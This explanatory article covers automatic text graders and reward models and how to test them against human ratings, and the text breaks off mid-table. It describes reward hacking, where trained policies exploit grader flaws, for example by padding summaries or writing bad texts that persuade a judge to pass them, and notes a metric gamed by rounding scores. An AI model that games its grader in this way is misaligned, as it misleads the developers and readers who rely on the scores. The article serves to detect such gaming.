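# Do automatic graders track human judgements of text quality, and do multiple reward functions prevent reward hacking?

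## What are automatic text graders, and what is reward hacking?

An automatic text grader is a program that scores a text's quality, or picks the better of two texts, without a person reading them. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation have long relied on graders because having people rate every new system is too slow and expensive. Developers now also use graders to train language models. The model produces text, the grader scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that later texts score higher. Reward hacking occurs when scores rise because the text exploits the grader's mistakes, while human readers would find it no better than before, or worse.

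### The families of grader

The simplest graders count the words that a text shares with a reference, which is a translation or summary that a person wrote for the same source. BLEU (2002), which became the most common metric in machine translation, computes the fraction of a candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, usually for n from 1 to 4. It then takes the geometric mean of these fractions and lowers the result if the candidate is too short. For summaries, *ROUGE* (2004) introduced four measures that count the n-grams, word sequences or word pairs that a machine summary shares with human-written ones. The metric chrF counts shared runs of characters, so "tablet" partly matches "tablets".

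An invented example shows where counting goes wrong.

- Reference: The doctor advised the patient to stop taking the tablets.
- Candidate A: The doctor advised the patient to start taking the tablets.
- Candidate B: The physician told the patient to come off the pills.

Candidate A shares nine of its ten words and seven of its nine two-word sequences with the reference. Candidate B shares five of ten words and two of nine sequences. BLEU, ROUGE and chrF all rank A higher, but any reader would prefer B because A reverses the medical advice. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

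BERTScore compares the meanings of words instead of their spellings. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token's context. BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The average similarity over the reference's tokens is called recall, the average over the candidate's tokens is called precision, and the usual score combines the two. If the candidate has "physician" where the reference has "doctor", it still gets most of the credit it would get for an exact match.

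BERTScore uses no human ratings, whereas learned metrics are trained on texts that people have already scored. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that converts the source, the candidate translation and the reference into embeddings, computes products and differences between them, and passes these to a small network that outputs a score. Training minimises the squared difference between that score and the human one. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example, MetricX-25, which adapts Google's Gemma 3 language model to output a single number. Its training data came from WMT, an annual machine translation evaluation. Some of the data consists of ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts. The rest comes from professional translators who marked errors, where a minor error generally adds 1 point and a major one 5.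 Learned metrics have little basis for scoring texts unlike their training examples, so the team also added artificial bad translations, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, which were too rare in the ordinary data.

Reward models also learn from people, usually from choices between two texts. Researchers developed this way of learning from human feedback for simulated robots and Atari games before they applied it to summaries, where dissatisfaction with ROUGE was one motive. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) reported, from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, that ROUGE could hardly identify the individual summaries people found appealing, and proposed learning a reward from the ratings themselves. A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked paid labelers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit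 post, many thousands of times over, and trained a model $r$ to predict the choices. For a post $x$, a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores amount to a prediction of 50 per cent that a person prefers the first summary; a lead of 1 point means about 73 per cent and a lead of 2 about 88. Only the difference matters, so a reward model's score has no natural zero.

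The newest family of graders consists of general language models prompted to grade text, with no special training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In single-answer grading, the model scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. The prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950), while single scores can miss small differences and may shift if the judge model changes.

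An LLM judge can also work from a rubric, a list of criteria that it checks separately and whose weighted results add up to a score. One entrant in the 2025 WMT evaluation came close to this by producing seven scores from 0 to 10, for aspects such as "fluency and coherence", before an overall score from 0 to 100. The newer families of graders have not replaced the older ones. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 graders with human raters. These included BLEU, chrF, BERTScore, COMET, MetricX-25 and twelve general language models with a standard prompt.

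Some tests of automatic graders don't use human raters. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) evaluates LLM judges on the two usual kinds of benchmark, response pairs and single ratings. In both kinds, the "correct" answers come sometimes from people and sometimes from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When they come from GPT-4, a high score shows that the judge agrees with another automatic grader.

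### From measuring text to optimising it

A grader has no effect on text when it only scores what has already been written, but it does once somebody uses the scores to decide which text to produce. Suppose a grader overrates some texts and underrates others at random. Whoever keeps the highest-scoring texts will keep a disproportionate share of the overrated ones, even if nobody tried to fool the grader.

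*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked the competing systems automatically and warned that the ranking may favour systems that generate several translations and choose among them with a technique such as automatic quality estimation. An official ranking based on human evaluation was to replace it. In an analysis of translation systems that "hill-climb" metrics, Lavie and colleagues measured how well graders agreed with human raters on all systems and on a selected set. A score of 1 would mean that the grader and the raters always reach the same statistical conclusion about which system is better. A 2022 version of COMET scored 0.709 on all systems and 0.770 on the selected ones, while chrF barely changed (0.789 and 0.786). One would expect this pattern if some developers had tuned their systems towards COMET-like graders and none had tuned towards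 character-based graders such as chrF, although the comparison alone does not prove it.

The simplest way to optimise against a grader is best-of-n, which generates n candidate texts, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged. It also limits how strongly the output can be optimised, because a text can be selected only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of being generated in a single draw. With n = 16, no text becomes more than sixteen times as likely as before.

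Reinforcement learning changes the model and has no such built-in limit. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a text, a reward function (any rule or model that turns an output into a number) scores it, and the algorithm makes the word choices behind high-scoring texts more probable. When the reward function is a reward model built from human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard recipe. Forty contractors first wrote example answers, which the team used to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. The contractors then ranked outputs from the resulting models, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the policy on new prompts,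 with the reward model scoring each answer. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

RLHF remains a central method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current version November 2026) calls it a crucial tool and covers both reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, the family of techniques that includes best-of-n. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes RLHF from training that takes its reward from AI judges or from automatic checks, such as unit tests for code.

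Developers usually add a brake. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy receives

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes text $y$ in response to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability for the model before reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, hence the name KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and reduced it to 0.0325 for larger reward models on the grounds that better reward models are harder to over-optimise.

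Suppose training makes each token in a 100-token text 10 per cent more likely. The whole text is then about 13,800 times as likely. The natural logarithm of that is 9.5, so with $\beta$ at 0.05 the penalty is roughly half a point of reward. Best-of-n would need almost 14,000 candidates to make a single text that much more likely.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into one way of writing, and it keeps the policy's texts similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are somewhat reliable. But the penalty measures only distance, not quality, so a small change of style that exploits a flaw in the grader will receive only a small penalty.

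### Proxy, target quality and reward hacking

Developers want to improve a text's target quality, which is what the people concerned would judge the text to be worth. Training procedures have no direct access to this quality, so they use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. Wang and colleagues write $r^*(x,y)$ for the target and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy, and call the difference $r^* - \tilde r$ the proxy gap. The gap becomes a problem when the proxy scores a worse text above a better one, as the overlap metrics did with the doctor's advice. A grader that gave every text ten points too many would still rank the texts correctly, and optimising against it would work.

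Reward hacking means exploiting such errors to raise the proxy score without improving the target quality, or while harming it. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition from Skalse and co-workers, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. Wang and colleagues' own description is wider and includes models that maximise the proxy "without fulfilling true task intent". Suppose a policy learns to pad its summaries because the reward model favours length, and readers do not mind either way. Under the formal definition this is not hacking, because the true reward has not fallen. The wider definition is more useful for judging graders because it covers cases like this, where the score rises but the summaries are no better.

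Whose judgement a grader should match is partly a matter of choice. Ouyang and colleagues say their method aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general. Human ratings can also differ from the judgement researchers want to capture. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which labelers thought highly of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Human ratings are still the closest available evidence of what readers value, provided the raters resemble the readers and have the time and knowledge to judge.

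Real improvement and reward hacking both raise a proxy score, so a rising score is not enough to distinguish them. The study of graders and the search for defences against hacking therefore depend on each other. Suppose a developer combines several reward functions, hoping that a text which exploits one will fail another, and the combined score rises during training. To find out whether the text improved, the developer needs a judge that played no part in the training, either a group of people or a held-out grader, which is used only for checking. If the held-out grader has the same weakness as the graders in the reward, texts that exploit that weakness will score well on both, and the defence will appear to have worked when it has failed.

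A held-out grader has to agree with readers on the text that optimisation produces, and earlier agreement on ordinary text does not guarantee this. When Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare summaries from models without reinforcement learning, ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57 per cent of the time. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance. Their reward models agreed with labelers on 62 per cent of comparisons of these summaries, but the same study found that optimising harder against a reward model eventually produced summaries that labelers judged to be worse. Only readers' judgements of the optimised text can establish whether a held-out grader agrees with them on it.

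## How can a human study test whether a grader tracks readers?

To test a grader against readers, researchers have people rate a sample of texts, run the grader on the same texts and compare the two sets of scores. They call this meta-evaluation. Many researchers collect no human ratings. In *Pearmut* (2026), Zouhar and Kocmi reviewed 82 papers on translation models from 2025 conferences and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

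### Texts, raters and systems

The sample should resemble the texts the grader will score in use. If developers will use the grader to compare systems, they need texts from many systems. If the grader will choose among several answers to one prompt, people have to rate several answers to each prompt. If the grader will supply a reward, the sample should include text from the policy trained on that reward.

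In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five language models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of the same 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 3,560 sentences. People rated 60 of them, 12 from each model. The team chose these 60 to cover interviewers and teachers equally, short and long excerpts, and complete and broken-off sentences. Such a sample shows how a grader performs on varied text, but its average does not estimate the average for the whole collection unless the analyst weights each kind of text by how common it is.

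Three of the four trained evaluators rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with the full transcript at hand. The researchers averaged these scores to rank the models, then compared that ranking with the judge's. The rank correlation was 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. If the two rankings were unrelated, the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero would be 0.28 (the p-value).

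The result is inconclusive because the study compared only five models, which gives the correlation five data points however many sentences the judge scored. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 21 match the human order at least as well as the judge's did, so a judge that ranked the models at random would do this well 17.5 per cent of the time. By the usual approximation, the same correlation across twelve models would have had a p-value below 0.05. The 2022 and 2023 WMT data that later studies of graders used had between 12 and 15 systems for each language pair. People and the judge put the same two models at the bottom, and Han and colleagues therefore suggest using LLM judges to eliminate weak models, but a random ranking would also put those two at the bottom one time in ten.

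The raters should be the people whose judgement matters, or people who judge as they would. WMT moved from crowd workers to professional translators, and Deutsch, Foster and Freitag describe the translators' scores as more reliable in *Ties Matter* (2023). The choice of raters can change the result. Cong, Hahn and colleagues found in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) that LLM judges match human estimates of summary quality better when the panel includes only experts than when it also includes crowd workers.

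Raters also differ in strictness. If a strict rater happens to get most of one system's texts, that system will look worse than it is. Organisers can prevent this by giving every rater a similar mix of systems, or correct for it afterwards with a statistical model. Cong and colleagues use a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c.$$

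Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of text $i$, $\rho_r$ the strictness of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ the difficulty of the step from score $c$ to the next. Fitting the model to all the ratings together estimates each text's quality, adjusted for the raters' strictness. This only works if the raters' assignments overlap, since otherwise we can't distinguish a strict rater from a bad batch of texts.

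### Rating protocols and blinding

A rating protocol sets out what raters do with each text. In direct assessment, they give it a score from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark each error where it occurs in the text, label it minor or major, and assign it to a category such as accuracy. The score comes from adding up the errors. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark errors and their severity but not their category, then give the text an overall score from 0 to 100.

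One translation in the previous section told the patient to "start" taking the tablets instead of stopping. Under direct assessment, a rater might give it 20, but the score would not show why. An MQM rater would mark "start" as a major accuracy error. An ESA rater would also mark the word, then judge how much it harms the translation as a whole. Error marking takes longer and requires more skill, but it makes raters look for mistakes that a fluent sentence can hide.

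Pairwise choice suits small differences because people notice them more easily side by side, and raters don't have to use a scale consistently over hundreds of texts. But a choice does not record whether both texts were good or both bad. Pearmut, rating software by Zouhar and Kocmi, can combine some of the advantages of pairwise choice and scoring by showing several translations side by side while the rater scores each one.

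Raters should not know which system wrote a text or how the grader scored it, because either could sway them. Removing the system's name may not be enough, since in the interview study Gemini 2.5 Pro often stopped mid-sentence, and an evaluator could have learned to recognise its work. The order of texts should be random, and in pairwise choice each system should appear equally often on the left and on the right. Pearmut also offers a version of ESA in which an automatic grader marks likely errors in advance and raters correct the marks. This saves time but is a poor way to test the same grader or a closely related one, since raters who leave a doubtful mark in place will seem to agree with it. Attention checks, such as a text with an obvious planted error, help to find raters who answer without reading.

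Some texts have more than one defensible rating. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, in which a rater who sees both readings must still pick one answer, with response sets, in which the rater picks every answer that could reasonably apply.

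Forced choices cannot show how many raters would have accepted both answers, however many raters take part. Suppose 20 per cent of raters think a comment can only be toxic, 50 per cent think it can only be harmless, and 30 per cent accept both answers. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the result is 35 per cent "toxic" and 65 per cent "harmless". The result would be the same for a second comment that 35 per cent of raters think can only be toxic and 65 per cent think can only be harmless. But a moderator who removes any comment that at least half of raters would accept calling toxic would remove the first, which 50 per cent accept calling toxic, and keep the second.

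Guerdan and colleagues tested eight LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices. Measured against response sets, which include every answer a rater would accept, its decisions about what to filter were 30 per cent less consistent with the human ones than those of Mistral Small, which came second to last under forced choice. The team modelled the human response sets rather than collecting them. They assumed a probability that a rater who had answered "no" would also have accepted "yes", and varied it over the range they had measured in the LLM judges. The 30 per cent therefore shows only how misleading forced choice could be. Adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it is an easy remedy. Where forced-choice ratings already exist, the team found that collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100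 texts recovered most of the loss, again under their model of the raters.

### Measuring agreement on single texts

The commonest measure of item-level agreement is Pearson's correlation. For human scores $h_i$ and grader scores $m_i$ with averages $\bar h$ and $\bar m$, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}.$$

Pearson's correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation, which the interview study used, applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Kendall's correlation, if there are no ties, is $C-D$ divided by the total number of pairs of texts, where $C$ is the number of pairs that people and the grader put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Pearson's correlation is sensitive to extreme values. In an invented example, Deutsch and colleagues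 add one text that both people and the grader score very highly, and Pearson's correlation becomes 0.99 while Kendall's is 0.82.

None of these measures notices a grader that is always one point too strict. That does no harm when the scores only serve to rank texts, but it matters if a text has to reach a certain score to pass. Cohen's kappa compares the labels themselves and allows for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

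where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two sides give the same label and $p_e$ is the share expected if each kept its own proportions but labelled at random. Suppose a reader and a grader each pass 90 per cent of texts. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 85 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.17. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied both kinds of measure to 54 LLM judges. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and 27 also met the standard for kappa.

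Rank correlations can be misleading when scores are tied. In the English–German data from WMT 2022, 53 per cent of pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal MQM scores, mostly because neither contained an error. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which people score six texts 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One grader outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which gives different scores to the four texts that people consider equal. The version of Kendall's correlation that WMT used in 2022 is almost the same for both graders, at 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

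Their alternative is pairwise accuracy with credit for ties:

$$\text{acc}=\frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}},$$

where $T_{hm}$ counts pairs tied in both sets of scores, $T_h$ pairs tied only in the human scores and $T_m$ pairs tied only in the grader's. The first grader now gets 0.93 and the second 0.60. This would be unfair to learned metrics, which output long decimals and hardly ever produce an exact tie, so the authors add tie calibration. It counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. If gaps of one point count as ties, the second grader rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

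The old measure could also be gamed. WMT computed a correlation for each source sentence and averaged the results, but the correlation is undefined when a grader gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so those sentences were left out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded MetricX's scores into a few broad bands, which removed many hard sentences and raised its average correlation by a wide margin. Accuracy is defined for every sentence, so rounding can no longer remove the hard ones.

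### The ceiling set by rater reliability

Even a perfect grader would not correlate perfectly with human scores, because the human scores contain noise. Suppose a panel's average score is $h=t+e$, where $t$ is the score that a very large panel of similar raters would settle on and $e$ is random error. The reliability $R$ of the panel is the share of the variation in $h$ that comes from $t$. A grader that reproduced $t$ exactly would have a correlation with $h$ of

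$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{R}.$$

Adding raters raises the ceiling. If one rater has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ raters has

$$R_k=\frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}.$$

Han and colleagues report a reliability of 0.545 for a single evaluator's accuracy ratings and 0.782 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. The ceiling is therefore 0.74 with one evaluator and 0.88 with three, and would be 0.96 with ten. For nuance and coherence, three evaluators had a reliability of 0.744, which puts the ceiling at 0.86. These figures are approximate because the reliability coefficient they used assumes that the same people rated every text, whereas in this study three of the four evaluators rated each text, in rotation.

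A correlation of 0.6 on single texts is closer to the best possible result when the ceiling is 0.74 than when it is 0.96, and readers can't tell which ceiling applies unless the study also reports the panel's reliability. The ceiling holds only if the raters' errors are unrelated to the grader's. If tired raters reward long answers and the grader does too, the grader will match part of the raters' error, and its correlation can exceed the ceiling. Reliability also measures only whether raters agree with each other, so a panel that consistently overlooks factual mistakes can still be highly reliable.

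### Measuring agreement on systems

Developers often use graders to decide which of two systems is better. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) proposed testing graders on this task by measuring pairwise accuracy, which is the share of system pairs where the grader's average scores and the human averages favour the same system. This avoids a weakness of correlation, which one very bad system can inflate, as *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) notes in its review of earlier measures. But pairwise accuracy gives small and large differences between systems the same weight. If people find two systems practically equal, any grader has an even chance of getting full credit for that pair.

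Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, propose soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares how certain the two sides are. For each pair of systems, they shuffle which system gets which of the two scores for each sentence, repeat this 1,000 times, and record how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. This share is a p-value. If it is 0.01, the scores strongly favour system $i$ over system $j$; at 0.99 they strongly favour $j$, and at 0.5 they do not separate the two. With $p^h_{ij}$ from the human scores and $p^m_{ij}$ from the grader's, the measure for $N$ systems is

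$$\text{SPA}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|\right).$$

Suppose the human p-value is 0.02 and the grader's is 0.45. Both favour system $i$, so plain accuracy gives full credit. The soft version gives 0.57 because the grader's scores barely show a difference that was obvious to people. If the grader's scores show a clear difference ($p=0.01$) where people are undecided ($p=0.48$), the soft version gives 0.53.

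Soft accuracy also separates graders better than plain accuracy does. With 14 English–German systems in 2022, plain accuracy gave 21 graders only 11 different values, and five graders shared one value. Soft accuracy gave them 21 different values, and over six datasets it detected 31 per cent more statistically significant differences between graders. WMT adopted it as its official system-level measure in 2024. But it does not make up for a small number of systems. Five systems form only ten pairs, and these pairs are not independent, because each system appears in four of them.

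### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

A grader can agree well with the reference scores over a whole dataset and still be bad at choosing the best of several answers to one prompt. Some prompts are much easier than others for every model, so a grader that gives higher scores to answers to the easy prompts will have a decent overall correlation with the reference scores. That doesn't help with best-of-n selection, where all the candidates answer the same prompt.

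Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. The judge was GPT-5, which scored each answer from 0 to 100. The reference was a quality score that came with the released data and that Landesberg calls a proxy, so the results do not show agreement with readers directly. The analysis splits each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average:

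$$S_{x,i}=\mu_x+\varepsilon_{x,i}.$$

The overall correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. The correlation was 0.27 for deviations from each prompt's average, which are all that matters when choosing between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the reference scores and 74 per cent of the variation in the judge's.

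Landesberg then computed how much of the possible gain the judge achieved,

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice}-\text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best answer}-\text{quality of a random choice}},$$

and found 21 per cent. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6 per cent of prompts, when chance would give 25. One reason was that it used only about 20 different scores, so that two thirds of all pairs of answers were tied. If the four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and has an expected quality of 0.74.

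When the judge compared two answers directly, recovery rose from 21 to 61 per cent on 7,000 pairs. However, 500 of those pairs were easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, and direct comparisons did worse than single scores in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests LLM judges on the work of research agents, also found that they were less accurate at picking the verified answer from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when comparing it with just one. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because each extra candidate gives the judge another chance to choose wrongly.

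The choice of answers affects the result as much as the choice of measure. When Landesberg added the unhelpful answers to the main comparison, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. A study meant to support best-of-n should therefore have people rate several answers of similar quality for each prompt, and report both the correlation within prompts and the recovery.

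### When can a grader stand in for a rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a yes-or-no test of whether a grader can safely replace people, which a researcher can't determine from a correlation of 0.6. The test checks whether the LLM represents the rest of a panel of human raters at least as well as one of its members does. It needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 texts.

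It sets aside each rater $j$ in turn and compares two distances for every text, from the LLM's score to the scores of the remaining raters and from rater $j$'s score to the same scores. Suppose three raters give a text 4, 5 and 5, and the LLM gives it 5. With the first rater set aside, the LLM matches the other two exactly and the rater is a point away, so the LLM wins. With the second set aside, the LLM and the rater have given the same score, and the draw counts for both. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of texts on which the LLM does at least as well as rater $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the LLM. A t-test then checks whether

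$$\rho^f_j>\rho^h_j-\varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for the higher cost of human ratings. It is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests at once. Across ten datasets, results for models from 2024 ranged from nearly every model passing to none passing without worked examples in the prompt.

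The original test requires the same people to rate all the texts, which is rare in large collections. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this condition. They draw three human ratings for each text, compute the panel's agreement $R_h$ (corrected for chance, like kappa), replace one rating with the LLM's and compute the agreement again as $R_m$. They repeat this on random resamples of the texts, and the LLM passes if

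$$R_m-R_h+0.1\,(1-R_h)>0$$

in at least 95 per cent of the resamples. If people agree at 0.60, the LLM may lower the agreement to no less than 0.56. About 100 texts were often enough. With models up to GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself: of nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human raters, eight passed, and all 36 less accurate ones failed.

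The allowance grows as human agreement falls, and in simulations even random labels began to pass the test once agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. This excludes most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, the kind of judgement used to train reward models.

Both tests favour a judge that stays near the middle of the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal LLM under their test outputs the majority label or the average score, even if no rater would have given that score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a Thai bar examination answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, and three LLM judges scored between 5.5 and 6. The judges were closer to the panel's average than any examiner was, though the examiners disagreed about whether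 the answer was good. Choosing judges by their agreement with the average would discard one that agreed with the first examiner. Where raters split into groups like this, a study should report agreement with each group separately.

### Correcting a large automatic sample with a small human one

A grader that fails these tests can still reduce the number of human ratings a study needs. Suppose people rate a random sample of texts from two systems and the grader scores these and many more. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses the sample to measure the grader's error and then subtracts it. They estimate the human score difference between the systems as

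$$\hat\delta=\lambda\,\bar A_{\text{rest}}+\left(\bar H_{\text{sample}}-\lambda\,\bar A_{\text{sample}}\right),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average difference in human scores, $\bar A$ the average difference in the grader's scores, and $\lambda$ a weight that depends on how informative the grader is.

Suppose the first system leads by 2 points in the human ratings of the sample. In the grader's scores, it leads by 5 points on the same texts and by 4 on the thousands of others. With $\lambda=1$, the estimated lead is 4 + (2 − 5) = 1 point. The grader's scores overstate the lead by 3 points, but they also show that the sample happened to favour the first system, since its lead there is 5 points rather than 4. The human ratings alone could not have shown this.

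For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average, however biased the grader is. When the unrated texts far outnumber the rated ones, the best $\lambda$ reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.6 therefore reduces it by about 36 per cent. A negative correlation would also help, since $\lambda$ can be negative. If the correlation is zero, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate uses only the human ratings.

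There is a simpler correction for yes-or-no decisions, which Gao and colleagues mention as a related method and which goes back to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Suppose a judge accepts a share $a$ of good texts and rejects a share $b$ of bad ones, both measured against human ratings. If a share $g$ of all texts is good, the judge passes

$$q=g\,a+(1-g)(1-b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{q+b-1}{a+b-1}.$$

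Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of good texts and rejects 70 per cent of bad ones. If 60 of every 100 texts are good, it passes 54 good texts and 12 bad ones, or 66 per cent of the total. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60, the true share of good texts.

Now a developer trains the policy against this judge. The texts get no better, but the bad ones become more persuasive, and the judge rejects only half of them.

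| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that readers consider good | 60% | 60% |
| Good texts that the judge accepts | 90% | 90% |
| Bad texts that the judge rejects | 70% | 50% |
| Texts that pass | 66% | 74% |
| Share of good texts, corrected with the old rates | 60% | 73% |

The old correction turns an 8-point rise in the pass rate into an apparent improvement of 13 points, although quality has not changed. It still assumes that the judge catches 70 per cent of bad texts, so the extra passes can only be explained by more good texts. With the new rejection rate of 50 per cent, the formula gives (0.74 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.60 again. Prediction-powered evaluation goes wrong for the same reason if its human ratings come from text written before the training, because the error it subtracts is no longer the grader's current error.

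The human sample must therefore include the optimised text, but it doesn't need to be large. Among 250 random texts from the trained policy, about 100 would be bad. If people identified them correctly, researchers could estimate the judge's rejection rate on them to within about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish 50 per cent from 70. They could also use the same ratings to estimate the share of good texts to within about 6 points, without using the judge. Further training against the judge can change its error rates again, so each new version of the policy needs a fresh sample.

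## How closely do automatic graders agree with people?

The best-known estimate of how often LLM judges agree with people, about 80 per cent, dates from 2023. It comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues put to six chatbots. GPT-4 and human raters, most of them graduate students, each chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with a rater in 85 per cent of comparisons, while two raters agreed with each other in 81 per cent.

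Both percentages leave out ties. With ties included as a third verdict, GPT-4 agreed with a rater 66 per cent of the time and raters agreed with each other 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 33. Many comparisons were also easy, since the chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained to follow instructions. Agreement was nearly 100 per cent for the most unequal pairs of chatbots and about 70 per cent for the closest. The study showed only that GPT-4 could replace one more graduate student in comparing the chatbots of 2023.

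### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. Of the three benchmarks, only MT-Bench records which answer raters preferred. JudgeBench's labels record which answer is objectively correct, in areas such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench consists of pairs with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer.

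| Benchmark | Comparisons | Raw agreement, ties left out | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
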